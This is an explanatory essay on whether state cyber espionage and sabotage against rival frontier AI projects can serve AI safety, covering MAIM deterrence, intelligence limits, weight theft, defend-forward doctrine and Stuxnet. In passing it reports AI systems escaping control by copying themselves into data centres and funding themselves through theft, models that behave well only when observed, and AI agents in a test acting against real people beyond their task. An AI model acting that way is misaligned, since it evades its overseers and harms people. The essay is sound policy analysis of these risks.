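# State Offensive Capability Against Rival AI Projects as a Tool of AI Safety

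## What the claim is and the concepts it relies on

A state's offensive capability is its ability to enter, disrupt or destroy computer systems or facilities that it does not own. States have used such capabilities against nuclear programmes and power grids. In recent years, some strategists have proposed using them against frontier AI projects, which are organised efforts, private or state-run, to build the most capable AI systems. One motive is to stay ahead of competitors by holding them back. Another is safety. On this view, a state that can spy on, disrupt or disable a dangerous AI project abroad makes a catastrophe less likely for everyone, including the people of the country it acts against.

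To illustrate the claim, suppose officials in state A must decide what to do about a private AI developer in a rival state, B. A's intelligence service has obtained some of the company's internal messages. The company is partway through a training run (the weeks or months of computation in which a developer makes a model from data), with six weeks left. Its senior engineers have written to management that they can no longer predict from their tests how the model will behave, and that they do not think they can control the finished system. Management has decided to continue because a competitor is a few months behind. B's government either does not know about this or has chosen not to act.

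### Why outsiders have a stake

People in A will bear the consequences of a training run that they can't vote on or inspect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this is true however the project turns out, because a state that loses control of a highly capable AI system endangers every other state, while one that keeps control has a tool that threatens its rivals' survival.

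Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Borders offer little protection against a rogue AI, one that nobody controls, because it could find computers and money anywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine such a system copying itself into scattered data centres and paying its way by theft, much as North Korea has stolen billions through hacking. They worry most about an accident that begins when a developer hands AI research over entirely to AI systems. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and safeguards that worked on one generation of systems would have to hold for later generations that nobody had had time to test. They think that running this process at full speed would probably lead to loss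 of control. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the engineers in the invented case judge their own model the same way.

The developer also has more to gain from taking the risk than outsiders do. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of that at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a chance of losing control of ten per cent or more, which is over thirty thousand times Compton's figure. A company or government that expects to win the race might find that risk tolerable, but people in other countries would face the same harm without sharing in the gains.

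Now suppose the engineers are wrong, and the company or B's government keeps control. The worry then is that one state would control superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of advantage. The lesser would let a state subdue others but leave nuclear deterrence in place, while the greater, a "strategic monopoly", would overturn the nuclear balance too. Many people doubt that either would follow. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that AGI (AI at about human level across most tasks) would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to apply it to something useful at a reasonable cost. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND expects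 superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields.

But states act on what they expect, and even a mistaken expectation can start a conflict. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, though he granted that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal.

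The two dangers call for different responses. If the company in B is about to lose control of its model, B's citizens are in as much danger as A's, so a warning to B's government might be enough. If the company is about to succeed, B's government may welcome it, and a warning would achieve nothing. A state that fears only a rival's dominance also has no reason to stop its own AI projects after stopping the rival's, and those projects would still carry the danger of lost control.

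Governments no longer treat these concerns as remote. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain" and called for laws to govern the pace of development. Anthropic had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). In the passage on that delay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) stated in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several of the practices for overseeing such systems,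 and that risks now emerge during development, before any release. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one hacking test took sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task, as it recounted in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. By September, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

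### Watching, disrupting, threatening, disabling

Officials in A can watch the project, disrupt it, threaten it or disable it. They could also try diplomacy, and most writers on the subject would want them to do that first.

Watching here means spying, which is obtaining information that its owner wants to keep secret while leaving the owner's systems working as before. Sabotage is deliberate damage or disruption, and cyber sabotage is sabotage through computer networks. Spying and sabotage are distinct by definition but harder to tell apart inside a network, because an agency that has gained access to read data can often alter it too, and a defender who discovers the intruder cannot be sure which one it intended. The same ambiguity affects the American doctrine of "defend forward", public since 2018, which calls for countering hostile cyber activity close to its source and outside US networks.

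Disruption sets a project back temporarily. If a training run produces a disappointing model or stops for a fortnight, the developer can find the fault and start again. Disablement stops a project permanently or for a long time, and may take physical force. The term also covers shutting down a rogue AI that has already escaped, when there may be no one in control of it to persuade or threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues place most of these acts on a single escalation ladder, from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattack and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities.

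Deterrence is the use of threats to discourage an act, and when it succeeds, nothing is damaged. It comes in two forms. Deterrence by denial persuades the other side that the act will fail. The company in B would not start a dangerous training run if it expected A to ruin every such run, because the money would be wasted. Deterrence by punishment persuades the other side that the consequences will outweigh the benefits even if the act succeeds. B's government might restrain the company if it expected A to retaliate against something else the government values. Denial requires that A can reach the project, while punishment requires only that A can hurt B somewhere and that B believes it would. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, rivals would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. MAIM relies mainly on denial.

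The timing of an attack also matters, because states have long claimed more latitude against an imminent attack than against a distant one. A preemptive attack answers an enemy who is about to strike, while a preventive attack comes earlier, to stop a future threat from arising. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. An attack on the training run in B would be preventive even if the engineers' fears were entirely correct, because a half-trained model does not pose an imminent threat. Writers on AI tend to blur the two terms. Hendrycks and colleagues use both for attacks on AI projects, as does Mazarr.

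### The case in five premises

The safety case for offensive capability needs all of the following to be true.

1. The project is dangerous to people outside its country.
2. Outsiders can tell that it is dangerous, early enough to act.
3. They can stop it or slow it.
4. Somebody uses the time gained to lower the risk.
5. Holding the capability does not create a larger danger than it removes.

The invented case makes premises 1 and 2 look easier to establish than they are, because the engineers have written down their fears and A has read them. In practice, engineers disagree, some overestimate or underestimate the danger, and a rival's spies see only fragments of the information. Delaney points out that there is no definite moment at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack.

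Premises 2 and 3 both depend on how developers build AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that outsiders can probably see and reach frontier projects now, because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. They also point out that for states to deter one another by threatening sabotage, each project's security must be strong enough to keep its model from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough to let rival governments monitor and interfere with the project.

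Premise 4 deserves more attention than it gets, because a delay has no safety value in itself. If A's own companies keep working at full speed while B's company recovers, the delay changes little except who reaches the dangerous system first. Delaney therefore ties the worth of a slowdown to the chance that researchers solve alignment in the time it provides. Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it sets a country's AI development back by six months. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). If he is right, a single successful act of sabotage provides a small fraction of the time A needs, and A would have to repeat it many times or use the pause to reach an agreement with B.

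Premises 1 to 4 must all be true, so moderate doubt about each one adds up to serious doubt about the whole. Delaney, for example, split the deterrence argument into three premises, gave them chances of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, and multiplied these to get about 25 per cent.

Premises 1 to 4 determine the capability's expected benefit, while premise 5 concerns the harm it might do. Suppose, using invented figures, that premises 1 to 4 have a 25 per cent chance of all holding in a crisis, and that the time gained would then cut the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. On average, the capability would cut that chance by 2.5 points. If holding it raises the chance of an equally terrible war by three points, it does more harm than good. Doubt about any of the first four premises reduces the expected benefit, but much of the harm occurs whether or not a dangerous project ever appears.

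### Possession, threat and use

Suppose A can wreck the training run. A reasonable person could give different answers to whether A should have built that capability, whether it should let B know about it, and whether it should use it in the next six weeks.

Holding an offensive capability has drawbacks long before any crisis. Tools for entering computer systems often depend on retained vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a state knows of and keeps secret for its own use. Everyone else who runs the same software stays exposed to them. B may also detect the preparations and assume the worst. A state that plans to use a cyber capability wants to keep it secret, but the capability can't deter B unless B knows about it. If A reveals enough to be believed, it may also reveal enough for B to fix the weakness that the capability exploits.

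A verdict on one also doesn't settle the others. Many people accept a threat of nuclear retaliation that they would be horrified to see carried out. Conversely, someone might reject any standing threat against foreign AI companies but approve the emergency shutdown of a rogue AI, perhaps with the host country's consent. A's decision about this particular run depends on details that can't be settled by a general policy, such as how good the stolen messages are and whether B's government would listen.

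Public debate often treats these questions as one. The published summary of CNAS's report recommends that American policymakers use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI effort. This is a form of planning, and policymakers might well conclude from it that intervention is a bad idea. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, introduced the same report as a proposal to "simply bomb their data centers". The report's author, Jacob Stokes, did discuss sabotage by a state that had fallen behind, but discussing an option, preparing it and recommending it are different things. Delaney similarly distinguishes predicting that states will sabotage one another's AI projects from wanting them to. Hendrycks and colleagues do both, though a critic could accept the prediction and deplore the sabotage.

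### Who holds which view

The best-known deterrence theorists are Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now the head of AI at Meta. They want states to recognise and manage the threat of mutual sabotage.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, want governments to build the legal and technical means to enforce a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, and then at some point to impose one. They treat a world in which states threaten to sabotage rival AI projects as a separate and worse scenario, from which states might still move to an agreement.

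Advocates of resilience would rather make societies and AI infrastructure hard to damage. Mazarr is one of them, and he wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI progress. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor resilience and set out a similar plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

Opponents of racing object to the contest itself. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei favours a slower pace but rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Someone who opposes racing can still favour or reject offensive capability. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development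 as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

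## Spying on foreign AI projects

Before a state can act against a dangerous AI project abroad, it has to find the project and judge it correctly. Its intelligence service would more likely have satellite photographs, some purchase records, a few published papers and perhaps one talkative employee than an admission from the engineers, which A's service had.

### What a government would need to know

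A government can't judge whether a foreign project is reckless without knowing how large it is, how close it is to a dangerous capability, what precautions its staff take and what its leaders intend. Size alone is weak evidence, since a rich developer may also be careful. A careless team poses no threat yet if it is years away from building anything dangerous. To assess the precautions, the government needs to know whether the developer's tests would expose a model that behaves well only when observed, and whether anyone on the staff can halt a training run. The leaders' intentions determine whether a warning to the host government could help.

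A project's physical infrastructure is the easiest part to see. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. Satellites can photograph the construction and the power lines, and trade records give a rough count of chips. An analyst can use these to estimate how much computation a developer could do, but not to tell what the computation is for. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

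Leading Chinese developers increasingly release their models for anyone to download, so American analysts can also test them directly. Arnold counts this as an American advantage. But a released model shows what its developer had finished some time ago, and the developer may have a better one it hasn't released.

Ideas are harder to observe than products. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built with much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models needed. It did this partly through better algorithms, so an estimate of its capabilities based on its chips would have been too low. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

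The hardest things to detect are how a developer uses its models internally and how seriously it takes safety. A developer could hand its research over to AI systems, the step that Hendrycks and colleagues most fear, on computers it already owned and without any new construction. Caution can be just as hard to see. Anthropic's delay of a training run in November 2026 is known because its chief executive announced it. Satellites probably couldn't detect a data centre switching to other work for six weeks.

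The visible signs therefore mostly indicate a project's scale. To judge whether the project is reckless, a government needs facts that it can usually learn only from inside. Even a spy there may collect the wrong facts. In *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?*, Baker (2025), a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), repeats a story about the intelligence briefings before the first American invasion of Iraq. The briefings reportedly covered the Iraqi leadership, social tensions and the order of battle in great detail, but nobody knew the answer when a general about to send tanks into the desert asked how deep the sand was. A spy in an AI company would similarly need direction from someone who understood which test results mattered.

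### Arnold's objection to sabotage-based deterrence

Arnold directs his argument at MAIM, the proposal for deterrence through threats of sabotage. He argues that a state that cannot reliably observe its rival will make mistakes. It may sabotage a harmless project and start a needless conflict, or it may miss a dangerous one until it is too late.

Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress towards superintelligence, as DeepSeek's success suggested. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for an intelligence service to follow. The work is spread out, and he counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some with several sites. Finally, spying provokes secrecy and deception, since a state that fears sabotage has good reason to make its project look less advanced than it is.

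A government that knows little about a rival's AI project is more dangerous if it also fears the rival. When it has ambiguous evidence that the rival is about to make a breakthrough, it could wait for better evidence. But if it believes that success would let the rival dominate permanently, it may decide that waiting is riskier than attacking by mistake.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who both work at the Center for AI Safety, concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They also think the difficulties Arnold raises are more manageable than he suggests. They write that in most projections, automated AI research takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They add that security at most developers is so lax that a well-resourced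 state can get at their information, and that data centre inspections and ways to verify where chips are could later supplement spying.

This is a reasonable defence of MAIM against the alternative of an unmanaged race, since governments would fear each other's projects even if nobody had proposed a theory of deterrence. But the safety case depends on outsiders being able to tell which projects are dangerous, and they are no better able to do so just because they would be equally ignorant without MAIM. Outsiders would also have less time to act than the estimated months to years, because they can start only once they notice that AI systems have taken over the research, which is one of the hardest things to notice.

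The point about lax security has better support, at least for American companies. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that neither company fully meets the third level of RAND's five-level standard. She considers this well below what protection against China would require, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Arnold thinks Chinese developers are probably much harder to infiltrate, because the state can watch its own citizens with few restrictions and has close ties to the companies. If he is right, China can see American projects better than the United States can see Chinese ones, and a deterrent that depends on mutual observation would be lopsided.

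### How many alarms would be real

Even accurate intelligence produces many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The following figures are invented, purely for illustration. Suppose that over many years an agency examines 200 suspected projects, of which 1 in 20, or 10, are truly dangerous. The agency catches 80 per cent of the dangerous projects, which is 8. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 190, which is 19. It has now raised 27 alarms, and 8 of them, or about 30 per cent, are real. As a formula:

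real share of alarms = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

= (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 0.30

A government that sabotaged every flagged project would hit a harmless one about seven times in ten.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows. If half of suspected projects were dangerous, 89 per cent of the same agency's alarms would be real. Two officials can therefore read the same report and reasonably disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks, as Barnett and Scher do, that all frontier development should stop will presumably assume a much higher base rate than someone who regards most AI companies as ordinary businesses.

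Lowering the threshold for fear of missing a dangerous project makes the problem worse. Suppose the agency does this on ministers' orders, and now catches 95 per cent of the dangerous projects but flags 30 per cent of the harmless ones. Only one in seven flagged projects would then be dangerous. A second source could help a great deal. If another agency, as accurate as the first originally was, independently checked the 27 projects it originally flagged, about 77 per cent of those flagged by both would be dangerous. But the two agencies' judgements would not be independent if both had read the same boastful memo.

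In this example, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. Of the 173 projects that the original agency did not flag, only 2 were dangerous. Not being flagged lowers the chance that a project is dangerous from 5 per cent to just over 1 per cent, provided that the most dangerous projects are not also the best hidden.

### Collection without sabotage

The best argument for spying on AI projects is that it can reassure a state that a rival is less advanced than it feared. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that the photographs alone were worth ten times the cost of the space programme, because earlier guesses had led the United States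 to build things it didn't need. In two arms control agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of observation, and not to deliberately hide weapons from them.

Fear of a rival drives AI development too, as it did for the managers in B, and a government might push its own developers for the same reason. Accurate information could calm such fears. CNAS, for example, judges that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so. An American official who believed this would have less reason to hurry. But spies might also increase the pressure by discovering that the rival is closer than anyone thought.

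Intelligence about a rival project is useful even when it is alarming and nobody wants to sabotage the project. A could warn B's government, strengthen its own defences, or go into negotiations knowing what to ask for. These responses do little harm if the alarm is false, so a government could sensibly take them on evidence that is only 30 per cent likely to be right. CNAS advises American policymakers to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, which would be worth doing under almost any policy.

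The comparison with satellites has limits. Satellites can photograph and count missile launchers and data centres because both are large, but they can't show how careful a developer is. CNAS itself acknowledges that the arrival of AGI might be neither a distinct event nor an observable one. To learn about a developer's precautions, a state would have to recruit people inside the company or break into its network. Unlike a satellite, which can only observe, software planted in that network might well be able to damage a training run.

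### The cybersecurity dilemma

The political scientist Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, analysed this problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016). He built on an older idea in international relations, the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself look threatening to others, who respond in kind until everyone is less safe.

Buchanan argues that computer networks make the dilemma worse. Breaking into a well-defended network takes time, so a state that might want access during a crisis has to obtain it in advance. States also break into foreign networks for defensive reasons, such as learning what attacks a rival is planning. A rival that finds an implant, the software an intruder leaves behind, cannot tell whether it is for spying or for preparing an attack. The cautious response is to assume an attack is being prepared, and perhaps to break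 into the intruder's own networks to find out more, which alarms the original intruder for the same reason.

Suppose that B's security staff find such an implant among the company's training computers, with three weeks of the run left. A only wanted to read the safety tests, but if it has also announced that it will sabotage dangerous AI projects, B has good reason to see the implant as preparation for sabotage. A more credible threat of sabotage therefore makes B less able to tolerate A's spying. B might respond by making the project more secret, which would leave A with less information than before and shut out independent researchers who might have noticed the danger.

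Defenders can reply that states regularly discover foreign spies in their networks without going to war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology routinely, even when little is at stake. Arnold grants that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other some leeway, but adds that botched spy missions sometimes came close to causing dangerous escalation. In May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the incident wrecked a summit in Paris. Discovery seems more likely to damage diplomacy than to start a war. But this experience comes mostly from spying on ordinary military and political secrets, and a government that thought its survival depended on one training run might be less patient.

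### From watching a model to stealing it

An intruder who can read a developer's files can often copy them. The most valuable files are the model's weights, the numerical values that determine what it can do. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without paying for the research and computation that produced it. Stolen algorithms and training methods are also valuable, because the thief can apply them to the next model.

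The safety argument for stealing a foreign model is that a government could test it directly, and would learn more about its dangers than it could from intercepted messages. But the copy would also show the government's own developers how their rival had built it, and might save them months of work. A state that began spying because it feared a dangerous foreign model could end up running the same model itself, with people who understand its faults less well than the engineers who made it. If the rival discovered the theft, it would know that it had lost its lead and might well speed up development. Arnold says there is a fine line between monitoring a rival and stealing its secrets.

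As Baker explains, a 2014 directive from President Obama and a 2022 executive order from President Biden forbade American agencies to spy in order to give American companies a competitive advantage. Agencies may still take commercial secrets for policymakers to use. Under these rules, an American agency could steal a Chinese developer's safety tests to inform the president, but it couldn't pass the developer's algorithms to OpenAI to help it compete.

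Support for this restriction is weakening. Baker thinks the United States should cautiously begin to help some companies with stolen secrets. *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) makes a similar argument, citing national security's increasing dependence on private technology. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Baker says that intelligence officers spying for companies would have to work closely with the executives and laboratories they served, because only the customer knows which secrets matter. An agency working that closely with American AI developers would struggle to convince China that it was spying on Chinese developers only for safety. Baker also suspects that Chinese military hackers ended up serving whichever companies paid them most, and warns that putting a price on secrets could create new risks for American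 intelligence too.

### What is publicly known

Most of the public evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from American officials and companies, and most of it concerns China. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

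The largest accusations concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It requires many queries but no break-in. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese developers had conducted 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the legal and security site Lawfare. In April a White House memo alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September the NSA and two other American agencies named six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) and judged that the Chinese government probably knew what they were doing, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

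These campaigns look more like commercial copying than state espionage. A government may know about a campaign without directing it. Toner (2026) also reminded the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation is not inherently nefarious, because developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models and academics use it in research.

Other cases involve insiders. A former CIA officer told the same committee that a Google engineer had stolen AI secrets for China and used them to build a company, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using 'largest intelligence apparatus in the world'*. OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices around the end of September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening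 Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reported that the authorities had charged one of the company's engineers with secretly installing it. The charge alone does not prove that the engineer installed the device or that any government was involved.

AI developers are behaving as though governments are trying to spy on them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, while Anthropic had recruited from American intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there and that it expected more to do so. If such measures work, they will make theft harder, but they will also hide more of what Hendrycks and Khoja expect rival states to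 be able to see.

Much less is public about American spying on Chinese developers. Arnold assumes that each country has watched the other's AI work for years, which is plausible, but he cites no specific operation. In October 2026 the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was planning a network of deep-cover spies who would pose as businesspeople. The article, *Pentagon looks to build a deep-cover spy program to confront China* (2026), describes the network as a covert part of economic warfare against China and other competitors. The Pentagon called the claims "simply not true", according to Xinhua's *Pentagon eyes deep-cover spy network targeting rivals* (2026). The accusations against the Chinese companies and the Google engineer are likewise about acquiring technology, and none describes an attempt to find out whether an American developer was being careful.

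## Cyber sabotage and defend-forward operations

Sabotage helps safety only by gaining time, so officials in A considering using an implant in the company's network need an estimate of how many days it would gain them. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier AI project. The available evidence comes from operations against a uranium plant, a propaganda company and a criminal network. The American military carried out two of them under a doctrine it has explained publicly.

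### Defend forward and persistent engagement

The doctrine dates from the Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Strategy 2018 Summary* (2018), in which the department said it would "defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity below the level of armed conflict. Russia and China did most of their hacking below that level, so a military that waited for an armed attack would have left nearly all of it unanswered. The department also committed to preparing cyber capabilities in peacetime for use in a crisis.

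Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations in computer networks, calls its approach persistent engagement. General Paul Nakasone, then its commander, wrote in *A Cyber Force for Persistent Operations* that the struggle for power had moved from open conflict to competition short of armed attack. His deputy, Charles Moore, later summed up the approach as being "in constant contact with our adversaries" (Department of Defense, 2021).

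The scholars Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett did most to develop the theory behind defend-forward operations. They argue that nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody uses the weapons, but states probe one another's networks every day, and nobody would believe a threat to punish each intrusion. They therefore want a state to keep its opponents busy replacing exposed tools, rebuilding servers and searching for intruders, so that they have less time to attack. In their theory, many small setbacks add up, so no single operation has to be decisive.

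Some of this work takes place on an adversary's networks without permission, but in "hunt forward" missions another government invites American specialists to look for intruders on its own networks. The team shares what it finds with the host and damages nothing that belongs to anyone else. One such team worked in Ukraine in the weeks before Russia's 2022 invasion. The encyclopedia article *United States Cyber Command* lists hunts in 18 countries and on more than 50 foreign networks, an undated total that has probably grown. A hunt forward mission could help an allied AI developer find spies who were after its model. It couldn't stop the training run in B, because B's government would have to invite the team in, and a government willing to do that could order the company to stop.

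Defend forward, as written, also does not cover that training run. The doctrine is about malicious cyber activity, and training a model, even recklessly, is not an attack on anyone's network. The same people and tools could sabotage the run, but a president would have to decide to use them for this new purpose.

### American policy in 2026

The Biden administration kept the doctrine. The Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023), which replaced the 2018 strategy, reports a "significant number" of operations under the doctrine since 2018.

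The Trump administration has taken a more aggressive line. In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, the White House promised to defeat adversaries before they breach American networks and said it would not confine its responses to cyberspace. The strategy contains no plan to stop dangerous AI projects abroad. Its closest commitment is to "frustrate the spread" of foreign AI platforms that censor, surveil and mislead their users, which addresses products rather than loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the administration would ask for new authority or money for offensive operations.

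On 12 August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme in which vetted American companies, under government control, will spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups (White House, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026). Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve every operation in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. A company may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract.

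The permitted targets are foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans and are neither part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction. Officials are to assume that a group is independent unless they have clear intelligence to the contrary. The company in B falls outside this definition because training a dangerous model isn't a cybercrime. A lawyer might argue that some Chinese AI developers qualify because of the fraudulent accounts allegedly used for distillation, but that would be a strained reading of a policy written with ransomware gangs and scammers in mind.

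The memorandum also shows that official practice now barely separates spying from sabotage. Its definition of a surveillance operation includes collecting information for later disruptive operations, and even some temporary disruption, provided that nobody intends to cause physical effects or affect whether the equipment can be used. If B's security staff found an American implant, an assurance that it was only for surveillance would do little to rule out disruption.

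It isn't clear how much the programme will do. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October the government was moving to appoint the programme's leaders but had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of companies big enough to matter will accept such ill-defined legal and operational risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* asks how officials will weigh damage to cloud services that criminals share with innocent customers. Extending the programme to AI projects would raise a further problem, because several of the American companies best able to disrupt a foreign AI developer are also its competitors.

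### Stuxnet

The most famous act of cyber sabotage is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Reporters, above all David Sanger of the *New York Times*, have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Stuxnet may not have broken all of them, since the centrifuges were unreliable and Iran routinely replaced perhaps a tenth of them each year. The number enriching uranium fell 23 per cent, from 4,920 in mid-2009 to 3,772 in early 2010, and then recovered.

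Officials and experts disagree about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Sanger reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at eighteen months to two years, but that other experts, some inside the government, were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) found the evidence of serious harm circumstantial and inconclusive. Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the period when Stuxnet was supposedly holding it back. She suggested that Iran may even have gained on balance, because the attack exposed weaknesses that its engineers could correct. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) also found the effect on enrichment modest and temporary. He stressed that the attack had taken years of preparation and detailed intelligence about one plant, and concluded that such operations are harder to mount, and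 easier to defend against, than most people had assumed.

These estimates differ so much partly because each depends on a guess about what Iran would otherwise have done. A year of stagnation was a real loss if its engineers would have installed new machines quickly, but it may have made little difference if shortages of parts or political caution were holding them back anyway. The official estimate also came from a government with an interest in the operation's success. Barzashka and Lindsay have the better evidence on enrichment, since Natanz produced more enriched uranium a month in 2010 than in 2009, but it might have produced much more without Stuxnet.

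### Two operations around American elections

Russia's Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online to inflame political arguments. The *Washington Post* reported in 2019 that US Cyber Command had cut off the agency's internet access on the day of the 2018 midterm elections and kept it offline for a day or so while officials counted the votes. President Trump later confirmed that he had approved the operation. A Russian news outlet linked to the agency admitted that the attack had damaged some equipment but called it a failure.

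Both sides could be right. The operation didn't put the agency out of business, since the agency was soon able to work again. But Cyber Command wanted to prevent a burst of false claims about the results during the count, and two days were enough for that. A two-day delay would be much less useful against an AI project, which would still matter afterward.

In autumn 2020 Cyber Command disrupted TrickBot, a network of more than a million infected computers that criminals rented out to ransomware gangs. Officials feared that someone would use it to lock up voting systems. Microsoft separately obtained a court order against the network's servers. By 18 October Microsoft and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified, including most of the replacements the criminals had set up. Ten days later American agencies warned hospitals of an imminent wave of ransomware from criminals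 who used TrickBot. By January 2021 researchers were seeing new TrickBot campaigns, and by that summer it was again among the most common malicious programs in the world. Its operators abandoned it in 2022.

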